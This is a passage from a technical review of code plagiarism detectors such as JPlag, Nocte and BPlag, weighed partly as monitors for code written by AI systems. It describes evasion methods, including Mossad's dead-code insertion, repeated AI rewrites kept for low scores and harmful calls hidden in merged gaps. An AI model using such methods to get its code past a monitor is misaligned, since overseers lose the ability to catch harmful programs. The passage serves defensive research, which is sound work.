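An AI author can also easily try again. One agent, given the same project and prompt three times, produced rewrites with similarity scores of 48%, 2% and 39%. Differences between runs with the same agent, project and prompt accounted for 61% of the variation in scores, while the choice of agent accounted for almost none. For each of the 18 combinations of agent and project, at least one of the three runs scored below 25%, and for 16 of them at least one such run also passed the tests. Someone who wanted a low score could make several attempts and keep the best. An AI author with access to the detector could do this by itself, which is a good reason to keep a monitor's scores hidden from the models it checks.

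A teacher usually sees only the finished program, but people who run an AI that writes code can also record which files it opened, what instructions it received and how it changed the code. In the study by Moumoula and colleagues, only this record showed that an agent had worked from the original code.

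## Undoing rewrites before programs are compared

A detector can match more of the disguised copies if it first converts every program to a standard form, a step called normalization. JPlag already does this on a small scale by leaving names out of its token sequences. Researchers at KIT have extended normalization to dead code, reordered statements and refactoring.

They were responding to Mossad, which Devore-McDonald and Berger presented in 2020. Mossad inserts statements into a copied program until a plagiarism detector's score falls below a chosen value. It compiles each version with strong optimization and keeps an insertion only if the compiled program stays the same. Each inserted statement can interrupt a run of tokens that the copy shares with the original.

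In *Preventing Code Insertion Attacks on Token-Based Software Plagiarism Detectors*, Krieg (2022) tried an early countermeasure for C and C++, a version of JPlag that dropped unused variables and some unreachable code while converting programs to tokens. Mossad's copies then received much higher similarity scores, but developers would have to adapt these rules to every other language.

### Removing dead code and sorting statements

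Token sequence normalization depends less on the programming language. *Detecting Automatic Software Plagiarism via Token Sequence Normalization* (Sağlam, Brödel et al., 2024) illustrates it with a program that prints the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10. The disguised copy adds an unused variable and swaps two statements.

```
original
printSquares() {
    int i = 1;
    while (i <= 10) {
        int square = i * i;
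        println(square);
        i++;
    }
}

disguised copy
printSquares() {
    int i = 1;
    boolean debug = false;
    while (i <= 10) {
        int square = i * i;
        i++;
        println(square);
    }
}
```

JPlag begins by annotating each token with the variables that its statement reads and writes. It marks a token as critical if the statement affects the program's behavior by some means other than variables, for instance by printing. A token is fixed if other statements must not move past it. Loops get a mark of their own, because a statement near the end of a loop can affect an earlier one in the next round. The disguised copy gets these annotations:

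| Statement | Token | Reads | Writes | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| int i = 1 | variable | – | i | – |
| boolean debug = false | variable | – | debug | – |
| while (i <= 10) | loop start | i | – | critical, fixed, loop |
| int square = i * i | variable | i | square | – |
| i++ | assign | i | i | – |
| println(square) | apply | square | – | critical |
| end of the loop | loop end | – | – | fixed, loop |

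JPlag then builds a dependence graph with one node for each statement. Some arrows link a statement that writes a variable with one that reads it. Others link statements that have to stay in order, either because swapping them could change a variable's value or because one of them is fixed.

Next, JPlag deletes dead code, which here means every statement whose data never reaches a critical statement. The value of `i` reaches the loop condition, and the value of `square` reaches the print statement. The value of `debug` reaches no critical statement, so JPlag deletes the `debug` statement.

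Finally, JPlag sorts the remaining statements by their distance from the start of the graph. Both println(square) and i++ have to come after the calculation of square, but neither depends on the other. JPlag breaks such ties by token type, and it uses the same rule for every program. The original and the copy therefore end up with the same sequence and a similarity score of 100%:

> method start, variable, loop start, variable, apply, assign, loop end, method end

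JPlag uses the graph only to rearrange tokens and still compares sequences, so it avoids matching whole graphs, which is slow. Normalization added 6.5 seconds to a 17-second run on 434 large programs (about 94,000 pairs). Teachers still see the original text, which may contain obvious signs of a disguise.

Sağlam and colleagues tested the method on four sets of Java programs. Inserting statements lowered the average similarity between copy and original to less than 25% in every set, and normalization raised it to more than 96%. Reordering statements had much less effect and never lowered the average below 90%, because few can be moved without breaking dependences between them.

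JPlag has included this normalization since version 5.0. *Obfuscation-Resilient Software Plagiarism Detection with JPlag* (Sağlam, Hahner and colleagues, 2024) compared that version with MOSS and with Dolos, another token-based detector, on copied programs from one Java exercise that had been altered by inserting and reordering statements. The median similarity was 100% for JPlag, 26.7% for Dolos and 7.5% for MOSS. Unrelated programs had a median of 4.5% in MOSS, so its scores hardly distinguished the copies from unrelated work.

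### Reversing refactorings with Nocte

Token normalization doesn't help when a copy just uses a different kind of loop, because the copy has no dead code to remove and no reordered statements to put back. Nocte, a tool that Maisch and colleagues built for this problem, reverses specific refactorings. It converts each program to a code property graph, then applies 14 transformations, each of which replaces one pattern in the graph with another.

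| Effect | What the transformations cover |
|---|---|
| Remove | Empty methods, constructors and classes; methods that only return a field or a constant; methods and constructors that only raise an error |
| Move | A constant, into the only class that uses it |
| Insert a value directly where the program uses it | Variables and constants that the program uses once; values wrapped in a container for possibly missing values |
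| Replace | If-else statements that test for "not" or "not equal", by swapping the branches; for loops, by while loops |

Nocte applies one transformation wherever its pattern occurs in the graph. Because one change can make another possible, it repeats the search until it finds no more matches, then moves on to the next transformation. Between two phases of transformations, it removes dead code and sorts the statements, much as token normalization does. Finally, it converts the graph back into tokens for JPlag to compare.

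Here is another copy of the program that prints squares. It uses a for loop and has no variable for the square.

```
printSquares() {
    for (int i = 1; i <= 10; i++) {
        println(i * i);
    }
}

original:  method start, variable, loop start, variable, apply,
           assign, loop end, method end
copy:      method start, loop start, variable, assign, apply,
           loop end, method end
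```

The two sequences share no run of more than two tokens, so the score would be 0% with a minimum match length of 3. Token normalization would not change the loops or the extra variable.

Nocte changes both programs. In the copy, it replaces the for loop with a while loop. In the original, it deletes the variable square and puts i * i into the print statement, because the program reads square only once. Apart from a pair of braces that produces no token, both programs now look like this:

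```
printSquares() {
    int i = 1;
    while (i <= 10) {
        println(i * i);
        i++;
    }
}

both:      method start, variable, loop start, apply, assign,
           loop end, method end
```

Many transformations keep the program's behavior the same only under certain conditions. For example, Nocte may replace square with i * i only if i * i still equals square at that point. In the earlier disguised copy, i++ came before the print statement, so the replacement would have printed the wrong squares. Nocte could make the replacement only after sorting had moved the print statement before i++.

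Maisch and colleagues illustrate Nocte with the square-root program and its disguised copy. Their normalized version merges d++ into the print statement, but none of the 14 transformations, as they describe them, would do that. The transformation for variables applies only to those the program reads once, and d++ changes d as well as reading it. Anyone judging a normalizer should therefore check its list of transformations and not rely on an example.

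### How the two studies tested the defenses

Sağlam and Schmid tested token normalization in 2025, and Maisch and colleagues compared it with Nocte in 2026. Both studies used the same four sets of Java programs by students:

- 27 programs that analyze a social network
- 28 programs that find the shortest way to connect a set of points
- 626 tic-tac-toe games
- 434 versions of a larger board game, with an average of 1,529 lines

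Sağlam and Schmid added two sets of C++ programs, one with 59 and the other with 18. They removed known plagiarism and used software to create new copies, so they knew which pairs were related.

Some of the copies contained inserted dead code. For Java, Sağlam and Schmid used PlagGen, which inserts statements at every possible position. For C++, they used Mossad, which stopped once JPlag without the defense gave a low enough score.

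For the other copies, a tool by Maisch refactored Java programs at random places. It turned parts of expressions into new variables, moved constants into new classes, swapped the branches of if-else statements, wrapped values in containers, and added methods and constructors. Both studies used it on 125 programs.

Both studies measured separation, but they are not independent tests. Sağlam and Schmid also worked on Nocte, and both studies used the same Java exercises and the same refactoring tool. Agreement between the studies is therefore weak evidence about other programs and other ways of disguising code.

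### Results for dead code and refactoring

Without normalization, JPlag did poorly against both disguises. Dead code lowered the median similarity of copied pairs to between 5% and 20%, and refactoring lowered it to between 14% and 35%. The refactored board games kept the highest scores, probably because complex changes are harder to apply throughout a large program. The next table gives the separation Sağlam and Schmid measured, in percentage points.

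| Programs | Dead code, JPlag alone | Dead code, with token normalization | Refactoring, JPlag alone | Refactoring, with token normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social network (Java) | 5.6 | 94.9 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| Connecting points (Java) | 19.6 | 99.7 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| Tic-tac-toe (Java) | −0.8 | 93.4 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Board game (Java) | 2.5 | 80.9 | 18.8 | 18.0 |
| First C++ set | 9.6 | 34.2 | not tested | not tested |
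| Second C++ set | 7.3 | 26.4 | not tested | not tested |

Token normalization removed almost all the effect of dead code in Java. For tic-tac-toe, the typical copy scored slightly lower than the typical unrelated pair before normalization and 93 points higher after it. The board game had the lowest of the four Java results, mainly because unrelated board games resemble each other more, but its copies still reached a median similarity of 97%.

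Nocte matched these results. Maisch and colleagues report a separation of 80 to 99 points against dead code for both Nocte and token normalization. Only Nocte was effective against refactoring, with a separation of 76 to 92 points. Token normalization did not help there, as its designers expected, because the refactoring tool neither inserted dead statements nor reordered existing ones.

The C++ results are much weaker. Token normalization raised the median similarity of copies to only about 40%, and some copies still scored no higher than some unrelated programs. Token normalization combined with a method that joins neighboring matches across small gaps reached separations of 61 and 62 points.

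Both the language and the insertion tool differed from the Java tests, so either could have caused the weaker results. The C++ annotations are the more likely cause, because the 2024 study applied Mossad's insertion method to Java programs and normalization still raised their average similarity to more than 96%. Monitor developers should test how well normalization works in each language the monitor has to read.

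Normalization can also make unrelated programs look more alike, because it removes some of their differences. Token normalization had almost no such effect. It changed the median similarity of unrelated pairs by −1.2 to +0.3 points, and Sağlam and colleagues found changes of less than 2 points at the upper end of the range.

Nocte raised the scores of unrelated programs more noticeably. Maisch and colleagues measured the increase with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen score with Nocte is higher than one without it, minus the chance that it is lower. Delta was 0.24 for the board game, 0.23 for tic-tac-toe, and negligible for the other two sets. If no scores tie, a delta of 0.24 means the score with Nocte is higher 62% of the time.

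Maisch and colleagues consider this increase too small to matter in practice. That is reasonable for a teacher, since the scores of disguised copies rise far more. But the number of false alarms a monitor raises depends on the highest scores among unrelated programs, which Cliff's delta doesn't measure.

Nocte is also slower than token normalization, though not prohibitively so. It took 9 minutes and 20 seconds on a notebook computer to process 407 board game programs, or about 1.4 seconds each. A monitor could normalize its library of known harmful programs in advance, but would have to repeat this whenever its builders changed a transformation.

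### Limits of the claimed near-immunity

Both studies describe their results against inserted code as near-immunity, and Maisch and colleagues use the same word for Nocte's results against refactoring. The refactoring tests support a narrower claim because, as they acknowledge, their tool made only changes that Nocte can reverse.

They point out that the tool and Nocte work independently. The tool edits source code, while Nocte changes a graph, and the two use different software libraries. The test is therefore a good check of whether the transformations work correctly on real programs, but it can't show how many of the refactorings a student or an AI model might choose are on Nocte's list.

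Maisch and colleagues took that list from published accounts of how students disguise code, and they left out large-scale changes such as redesigning the whole program. They wrote the transformations for Java and did not test them on other languages. Language models make many changes that the list doesn't cover.

The studies also did not test Nocte against a mixture of dead code and refactoring. Maisch and colleagues argue that combining the two would be no more effective than using either alone, because Nocte handles them in separate steps. But the steps affect each other. For example, Nocte removes a variable only if the program reads it once, so a second read in a dead statement prevents the removal until Nocte deletes that statement. Nocte's order of steps should solve this case, but only a test could show whether it solves the others.

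Some dead code is impossible to recognize by reading the program. A branch may depend on a condition that has the same result in every run but is too complex for Nocte to work out in advance, so Nocte has to keep both branches, including the one that never runs. Maisch and colleagues name this as an open problem. Better transformations can only reduce it, because no procedure can decide for every program whether a given branch will ever run.

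A monitor can safely normalize code only if it keeps everything it cannot prove to be dead. A branch that looks unused may contain hidden behavior that runs only on rare inputs.

Even Nocte's cautious transformations do not always meet that standard. It removes methods that only raise an error, on the assumption that they are not part of the program's intended behavior, but removing such a method changes how a program that calls it behaves. This matters little when comparing two programs, but a monitor should use the normalized version only for matching and search the original text for harmful behavior.

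A defense faces a harder test when the attacker has access to the detector. Sağlam and Schmid ran Mossad on 20 short C++ programs until JPlag's score reached 25%. They then repeated this with token normalization switched on, so that Mossad worked against the defended detector.

| JPlag's defense | Median time to reach 25% | Median growth of the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 and 48 minutes | 87% and 101% |
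| Token normalization | 72 minutes in both sets | 169% in both sets |

Normalization slowed the attack but did not prevent it. One likely reason is that Mossad can insert any code that an optimizing compiler discards, and the compiler probably detects more useless code than JPlag's annotations do. A similarity score of 25% is still above the 10% to 15% typical of unrelated programs, so a complete disguise would have taken longer.

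Sağlam and Schmid expect the extra time and the conspicuous length to deter students. An hour of computing time would hardly deter an AI author, but length remains a useful warning sign. A monitor could record the share of each program that normalization deletes and flag unusually high shares. It would have to check each function separately, because a 40-token function that grows by 169% adds only 68 tokens to the whole program.

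### Compiling and decompiling

Existing compilers and decompilers can do some of the same work without a list of transformations. A compiler translates source code into a lower-level form, and a decompiler turns that form back into source code. Java's compiler produces bytecode, which uses the same jumps for both for loops and while loops and can omit the names of local variables. The decompiler then writes every program in its own style.

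Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and Clark, in *A Comparison of Code Similarity Analysers*, give an example in which a disguise tool replaced for loops with while loops. One decompiler wrote both the original and the disguised version with while loops, and another wrote both with for loops. Either result is fine for a detector, as long as the decompiler treats all programs the same way.

They tested this idea by comparing 30 tools, including plagiarism detectors, duplicate-code detectors, compression programs and general text matchers. They took ten short Java programs and made nine altered versions of each, using a tool that disguises source code, a tool that disguises bytecode, and two decompilers. Comparing each of the 100 files with every file, including itself, gave 10,000 pairs, of which 1,000 had the same origin.

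The researchers rated each tool by its F-score, which combines the share of flagged pairs that really are related with the share of related pairs that the tool flags. A perfect tool scores 1. Before normalization, the results of some of the tools were as follows:

| Tool | Type | F-score | Related pairs missed (of 1,000) | False alarms (of 9,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFinderX | Duplicated code, tokens | 0.976 | 24 | 24 |
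| FuzzyWuzzy | General text matching | 0.876 | 176 | 58 |
| JPlag | Plagiarism, tokens | 0.864 | 196 | 58 |
| NiCad | Duplicated code, text | 0.773 | 346 | 38 |

After the researchers compiled and decompiled all the files, three of the tools made no mistakes. This normalization also improved the tools' results more generally, and the improvement was statistically significant.

The perfect results probably overstate the benefit, because eight of the nine altered versions of each program had already passed through one of the same two decompilers. Normalization therefore partly repeated the steps that had produced the differences. The test also excluded strong obfuscation methods. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues cite better evidence from ordinary software. In an earlier study of three real projects, two of the researchers found additional duplicated code after compiling and decompiling.

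The F-scores are also optimistic because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best settings and threshold for each tool. With its default settings, CCFinderX scored 0.578 instead of 0.976. Settings that were best for one set of programs worked poorly on another, so a monitor's builders can't just adopt the published settings.

Compiling and decompiling also requires complete programs. In another part of their study, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues tried to disguise, compile and decompile 259 Java files, but only 33 made it through every step. A monitor that receives single functions or unfinished changes would often need another method, such as comparing them as plain text.

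*Java Bytecode Normalization for Code Similarity Analysis (Artifact)*, a 2024 software release, provides evidence that different Java compilers and settings can produce significantly different bytecode from the same source. Its tool, jNorm, removes many of these differences. A monitor can also avoid the problem by compiling every program with the same compiler, but only if it receives the source code.

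## Matching programs that a language model has rewritten

Normalizing programs before comparison undoes only the changes the designers anticipated, and a language model can make many others. Researchers at KIT therefore added a step to JPlag that runs after it compares the token sequences and joins short matches that look like fragments of a longer one.

### Joining short matches

Sağlam, Niehues and colleagues, in *Mitigating Obfuscation Attacks on Software Plagiarism Detectors via Subsequence Merging*, describe the method, which they call subsequence match merging:

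1. List the runs of tokens that both programs share, including runs shorter than the minimum match length.
2. Look for neighbors, meaning two runs that follow each other in the same order in both programs, with no other shared run between them.
3. Merge two neighbors if each has at least two tokens and the gap between them averages no more than six tokens across the two programs. Delete the gap from both sequences.
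4. Repeat until no neighbors qualify. A merged run can merge again.
5. Discard every run that is still shorter than the minimum match length, and calculate the score from the rest.

The square-root program and its disguised copy can illustrate this. With a minimum match length of 4, the copy scored 0%. Here are the two sequences again, with shared runs of two or more tokens in brackets:

```
original:  1 [2 3 2] 4 2 [5 4] 5 [6 7]
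copy:      1 2 [2 3 2] 5 [5 4] 4 [6 7]
```

| Step | Longest run | Program lengths | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before merging | 3 | 11 and 11 | 0% |
| Merge 2 3 2 with 5 4 | 5 | 9 and 10 | 10/19, or 53% |
| Merge the result with 6 7 | 7 | 8 and 9 | 14/17, or 82% |

Merging joins neighboring fragments of matching code based only on their positions, so it works without information about how the code was changed. It treats an inserted statement and a different kind of loop the same way, since both interrupt a run of matching code. It also works in every language that JPlag can read. But the fragments have to stay in their original order, because two that swap places are no longer neighbors. Merging also can't help when a rewrite replaces a whole method, because no matching fragments remain there.

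The same tolerance can raise the scores of unrelated programs. The following method counts down from n and was not copied from the square-root program:

```
countDown(int n) {
    while (n > 0) {
        println(n);
        n--;
    }
    println("Go");
}

original:   [1 2 3] 2 4 2 [5 4] 5 6 7
countdown:  [1 2 3] [5 4] 6 5 7
```

Before merging, this program also scores 0%. Merging joins 1 2 3 with 5 4, and the score rises to 10/16, or 63%. Requiring neighbors of at least three tokens would prevent this, but it would also return the disguised copy's score to 0%. Sağlam and colleagues chose the limits of two and six by testing many combinations on student programs, and they advise users to adjust them.

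The effect was much smaller on real student programs. In six sets, Sağlam and Schmid found that merging raised the median similarity of unrelated pairs by 0.8 to 6.6 points, which they consider negligible. Their figures also imply that the upper quartile, the score that a quarter of unrelated pairs exceed, rose by 1 to 4 points. Neither measure covers the very highest scores, which matter most for monitoring.

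A monitor also has to check the tokens that merging skips. A gap of six tokens can hold several function calls, and JPlag calculates the score as if they weren't there. Someone could add a harmful call to a harmless program, and merging would skip it.

### Scattered changes and inserted code

Merging works best against many small, scattered changes. Sağlam and colleagues simulated these by replacing a random 25% of the tokens in each copy. A run of nine tokens then has only a 7.5% chance (0.75⁹) of staying intact, but the replaced stretches are mostly short. Merging raised the copies' median similarity by 30 to 44 points. Random replacement would break a real program, so the test measures only how well merging handles this pattern of damage.

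Inserted dead code is a more realistic test. The table shows the separation, in percentage points, that Sağlam and Schmid measured with each defense alone and with both.

| Programs | Merging | Token normalization | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network (Java) | 28.7 | 94.9 | 93.4 |
| Connecting points (Java) | 51.5 | 99.7 | 92.9 |
| Tic-tac-toe (Java) | 14.5 | 93.4 | 91.6 |
| Board game (Java) | 8.0 | 80.9 | 80.1 |
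| First C++ set | 26.0 | 34.2 | 62.5 |
| Second C++ set | 26.9 | 26.4 | 61.2 |

In Java, normalization leaves few gaps to close, so merging mainly raises the scores of unrelated programs, which reduces performance by up to 7 points. In C++, normalization probably leaves more of the inserted statements in place, and merging can close the gaps around them. A monitor for several languages would benefit from using both normalization and merging, since the loss in Java is small and the gain in C++ is large.

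The combination also slowed Mossad when it could test its insertions against the defended detector. Mossad needed a median of 110 minutes in one set of short C++ programs and 190 in the other to bring the score down to 25%, roughly four to five times as long as without a defense. The programs grew to more than four times their original length. An author who restructures code instead of padding it would not leave such an obvious sign.

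### Rewrites by GPT-4

Sağlam and Schmid also had GPT-4 rewrite student programs. They took five programs from each of five assignments and used 15 prompts on each program, ranging from requests for small structural changes to requests for a new implementation. They left out the board game for privacy reasons.

| Programs | Median similarity, JPlag alone | Separation, JPlag alone | Separation, merging | Separation, merging and token normalization |
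|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social network (Java) | 54.6% | 49.5 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| Connecting points (Java) | 66.7% | 66.7 | 77.8 | 76.3 |
| Tic-tac-toe (Java) | 28.2% | 22.1 | 31.2 | 30.1 |
| First C++ set | 19.7% | 9.9 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| Second C++ set | 41.3% | 29.3 | 36.7 | 35.7 |

On most assignments, even the undefended detector recognized GPT-4's rewrites more easily than programs full of dead code. Merging alone increased the separation by up to 18 points, and merging with normalization increased it by up to 19. On the first C++ set, merging alone added only half a point, and combining it with normalization left the separation lower than with no defense. Sağlam and Schmid suggest that the C++ programs may have been too short or that GPT-4 may have changed their behavior. Length probably doesn't explain the result on the first set, whose programs averaged 282 lines, the highest average of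 the five sets.

The rewrites' scores varied widely around the medians. On the social network assignment, the middle half of the scores ranged from 28% to 81%. The assignment affected the scores more than the prompt did, so a monitor's builders can't estimate its performance from one kind of program.

Merging also tended to help most with the copies that already scored high. On tic-tac-toe, it raised the upper quartile of the rewrites' scores from 61% to 76%, but the lower quartile only from 11% to 18%. On the first C++ set, the lower quartile rose by less than a point, to 10.5%, while the median for unrelated pairs rose to 12.6%. At least a quarter of those rewrites therefore scored as less similar to their source than a typical unrelated pair. Merging still helps a teacher who wants a clearer ranking, but a monitor has to catch the lowest-scoring copies.

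Some of the low scores may belong to programs that no longer worked. GPT-4 sometimes returned incomplete code, and for three programs of more than 300 lines, over 50 attempts produced no valid version.

### Why these changes escape a list of reversals

Nocte, which reverses 14 specific patterns, had almost no effect on GPT-4's rewrites. Maisch and colleagues tested it on 80 rewrites for each of three Java assignments. Cliff's delta, which compares the copies' scores with and without the defense, was between 0.04 and 0.09. Merging had a larger but still small effect, between 0.11 and 0.20. In the rewritten programs, they found new kinds of loops, different algorithms and calls to library functions. They could add rules for the loops, but they think Nocte can't reverse the other two changes.

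ChatGPT's accounts of its changes show a similar mixture. Karnalim, Setiawan and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning approach to detect GAI-disguised academic programming plagiarism*, had ChatGPT disguise students' Python programs and list what it had changed. It most often reported renaming variables (76 times), which token-based detectors ignore. But it also reported restructuring code (44 times), changing loops (25), calling library functions differently (22) and changing data structures (21). Each of these categories covers many different edits, and a normalizer would need a separate rule for each edit.

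Undoing some of the edits may not raise the score at all. Suppose a rewrite changes every fourth token. The unchanged runs are then three tokens long, and JPlag ignores runs shorter than nine. If a normalizer reverses every second change, the runs grow to only seven tokens, so the score stays at 0%. Merging would help here because it can join the runs across the remaining changes. Neither normalizing nor merging can do much when the rewrite uses a different algorithm, because few of the original tokens remain.

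A language model's mistakes can also keep a copy from reaching the same standard form as its source during normalization, even if every deliberate change is on the list. If a mistake changes the program's behavior, reversals that preserve behavior can't undo it.

In *Towards Robust Plagiarism Detection in Programming Education*, Maisch, Hagel and Bartel (2025) let similar tokens match even if they are not identical. They arrange the token types in a tree and calculate the similarity of two types as 2d / (d₁ + d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the depths of the types and d is the depth of their closest common ancestor. "For loop" and "while loop" are both at depth 3, under "loop" at depth 2, so they count as two thirds of a match. The method can also skip an unmatched token, at a penalty, and continue the match.

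On GPT-4's rewrites for three Java assignments, tolerant matching increased the separation by 1 to 6 points, while merging increased it by 9 to 18 points. Tolerant matching also raised the median similarity of unrelated tic-tac-toe programs from 6.1% to 12.8%, so much of the similarity it added was between programs that had only the task in common.

### Newer models

None of these tests of merging, Nocte and tolerant matching used a model newer than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so their results are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Moumoula and colleagues tested coding agents that used newer models. When these agents rewrote programs with a new architecture, the median similarity was lower than GPT-4's on any of the five assignments. This comparison is rough because the programs and instructions differed.

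A low score alone doesn't show that merging would fail. Programs with inserted dead code scored just as low, yet merging recovered part of the loss because the original statements remained in order. A new architecture moves and replaces statements, so merging would probably recover less. Merging needs to be tested on rewrites by current models before anyone relies on it.

### A detector trained on disguised copies

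Karnalim and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize copies that ChatGPT had disguised. Their description of the experiment omits the version of ChatGPT. The classifier receives 23 numbers for each pair of programs. Five measure similarity, including one from greedy string tiling and three from neural networks trained on code. The other 18 count features that the researchers consider typical of AI-written code, such as recursion and list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python).

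The data came from one university course with 13 weekly assignments. The best version of the classifier labeled 89.17% of 6,344 pairs correctly. Greedy string tiling with a threshold of 50% labeled 41% correctly and found 9% of the pairs marked as plagiarized. The neural networks found nearly all of those pairs, but only about 25% of the pairs they flagged were marked as plagiarized. That is also the share in the whole dataset, so at this threshold the networks were flagging almost every pair.

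The classifier's advantage is smaller than it looks from these numbers. Calling every pair innocent would have been right 75% of the time. Recall is normally the share of plagiarized pairs that a classifier finds, but the recall reported here is 89.17%, the same as the accuracy. The two are always equal when recall is averaged over plagiarized and innocent pairs, weighted by the number of each. If recall was calculated this way, the published figures together imply that the classifier found about 70% of the plagiarized pairs and falsely flagged about 4% of the innocent ones. The figures for string tiling are not averages of this kind, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

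The labels cause a bigger problem. The researchers made three disguised copies per assignment in each of two classes, which gives at most 78 pairs of a copy and its true source. But they labeled 1,583 pairs as plagiarized, because they also paired disguised copies with other students' programs that they judged similar. At least 95% of the positive examples therefore pair a ChatGPT rewrite with a program it did not come from. The classifier may have learned mainly to recognize ChatGPT's style. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers split the data by pairs, so the same disguised program could appear in both the training and test data.

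A classifier that recognizes a model's style could help a teacher check whether a student used ChatGPT, but it would be of little use to a monitor at an AI company, where a model writes the harmless code too.

### Programs by the same model resemble each other

Token-based detectors also find similarities among programs that a language model writes from scratch. Sağlam and Schmid had GPT-4 write 50 programs from the description of each of three Java assignments. JPlag gave pairs of these programs a median similarity of 20% to 33%, compared with 0% to 6% for pairs of students' programs. Merging increased the difference on all three assignments, by 1 to 9 percentage points.

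For tic-tac-toe, the researchers ranked about 220,000 pairs of student and GPT-4 programs by similarity, using merging and normalization. The 158 most similar pairs included 90% of the GPT-4 programs, and the 711 most similar included all 50. The researchers attribute the resemblance to how consistently the model answers the same request, and note that its programs were often shorter than the students'. The GPT-4 programs did not fully meet the assignments' requirements, so the result may not hold for models that solve such tasks properly.

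If newer models show the same resemblance, it will affect any monitor that compares new code with a library of known harmful programs. When one model wrote both the library and the code under review, harmless programs may match the library more closely than unrelated human programs would. The monitor's builders should therefore set its similarity baseline using harmless code from the same model, because a baseline from students or other human programmers would make too many harmless programs look suspicious.

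## Comparing what programs do when they run

A language model's rewrite of a program may leave few of the original statements for a detector to match. But a semantics-preserving rewrite has the same outputs and effects as the original, so a detector that compared only those would still match the two programs.

A detector can compare outputs only for the inputs it tries, and both programs have to accept those inputs. *How are functionally similar code clones syntactically different?* (Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier tool that ran pieces of code on random inputs and compared the results. It found few matches, partly because pieces that did similar jobs expected their data in different formats. Wagner and colleagues tried another tool that combines ordinary runs with symbolic execution (running a program on symbols that stand for any value). Its developers had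 reported that it found 92% of the related pairs in earlier benchmarks, but it found only one pair among C programs that solved the same programming contest problems.

All correct answers to an assignment produce the same outputs, so behavioral plagiarism detectors mostly compare the calculations each program performs and the library functions (ready-made functions that come with the language) it calls.

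### How BPlag compares two programs

Cheers and colleagues, who compared 11 detectors in the study described earlier, built a behavioral detector for Java called BPlag. They present it in *Academic Source Code Plagiarism Detection by Measuring Program Behavioural Similarity*. It works in four steps:

1. Run the program symbolically. The square-root program, for example, receives a symbol for n instead of a number. Where a condition depends on a symbol, BPlag copies the program's state and follows both branches. It runs each loop at most three times and each recursive method at most twice, so that it always finishes.
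2. Record the events on each path: calculations, comparisons, reads and writes of stored data, and library calls. BPlag doesn't run the library functions. It notes each call and continues with a new symbol as the result.
3. Turn each path into a graph of data, operators and library calls. Arrows show which data enters an operation and which comes out. The graph leaves out the order of events.
4. Match the graphs of the two programs. BPlag first pairs operators and library calls that have similar neighbors, then extends the match outward. It scores two graphs with JPlag's formula, counting matched graph elements instead of matched tokens. The similarity of the programs is the average score of their best-matching graphs.

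If the square-root program goes through its loop once, its graph contains these operations:

| Code | Operation | Data in | Data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| i < n | Comparison | 0, n | true |
| sqrt(i) | Library call | 0 | a new symbol, r |
| d++ | Addition | r, 1 | r + 1 |
| println(d) | Library call | r + 1 | nothing |
| i++ | Addition | 0, 1 | 1 |
| i < n | Comparison | 1, n | false |

The disguised copy uses a while loop and merges d++ into the print statement, but it performs the same six operations on the same data. BPlag should therefore score it at or near 100%, whereas JPlag scored it 0% with a minimum match length of 4. The graph also keeps the names of library functions, which JPlag's tokens leave out, so a monitor could tell a harmless call from a harmful one.

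BPlag is less tolerant of changes to the library calls. For example, Java has several ways to read a file, and each leaves different calls in the graph. Cheers and colleagues accept this weakness so that BPlag doesn't flag every correct assignment. A monitor's builders could instead group library functions by their effects, so that all ways of reading a file count as one operation.

### BPlag's accuracy and cost

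Cheers and colleagues tested BPlag on 12 sets of student assignments, with 22 to 170 programs in each. They took five programs from each set and used software to create 12,000 disguised variants at levels 1 to 5 of the scale of disguises. The intensity of a disguise is the chance that the software makes each possible change, as in their comparison of 11 detectors.

For each set, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated the variants from unrelated pairs. They then counted every variant below it and every unrelated pair above it as an error. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the number of variants. Sim is another detector that compares tokens.

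| Variants | BPlag | Sim | JPlag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All levels, 40% intensity | 0.57% | 1.53% | 6.63% |
| All levels, 60% intensity | 1.80% | 8.73% | 7.83% |
| All levels, 100% intensity | 9.60% | 31.87% | 35.77% |
| Level 5 only, 100% intensity | 18.3% | 95.8% | 80.5% |

The overall figures overstate how well all three tools handle heavily disguised code, because two fifths of the variants change little more than layout and names. At level 5 and full intensity, BPlag's error rate is nearly twice its overall rate, but its lead over the other tools is also much larger.

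All three would probably do worse in real use, where nobody knows the best threshold in advance. The software also made only 19 kinds of change, and none at level 6, which includes new decision logic. Language models make such changes, so the test gives little evidence of how well BPlag would recognize their rewrites.

BPlag's main weakness in these tests was added values that the program doesn't need. At 60% intensity, level-3 disguises lowered its scores by an average of 18.2 points, but by only 1.1 points when redundant constants and unnecessary starting values for variables were left out. Each added value adds a node to the graph that has no counterpart in the original. BPlag could ignore nodes with no connections, but Cheers and colleagues caution that someone may have put them there deliberately, and they left this fix to later work. The fix would also miss added values that the program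 uses in pointless calculations. Dropping all data that never reaches a library call or a result would remove those too, much as token normalization removes dead code.

BPlag took an average of 4.55 seconds per pair of programs, compared with 2.41 for JPlag. The real gap is far wider, because JPlag's time includes restarting it for every pair. JPlag normally compares a whole class in one run, which took only seconds in the normalization study. BPlag would need about 24 hours on a single processor core for the largest set here, which has 14,365 pairs. A monitor could use BPlag to recheck a few suspicious programs, but it would hardly be practical for comparing every new program with a large library.

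### Birthmarks from real runs

Other detectors observe what a program does when it runs on actual inputs. A dynamic birthmark is a set of features recorded from such runs that should stay the same in a copy and differ in an independently written program. Most of this research is meant to catch companies that sell stolen software, so the tools usually work without source code.

Schuler, Dallmeier and Lindig, in *A Dynamic Birthmark for Java*, record the calls that each library object receives while a program runs, then cut the record into a set of short overlapping sequences. If a stack (a list that returns the newest item first) receives the calls pop, empty, peek and peek, the sequences of length two are pop–empty, empty–peek and peek–peek. The similarity of two sets is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. A version of the program without the second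 peek would have two of the three sequences and score 0.67.

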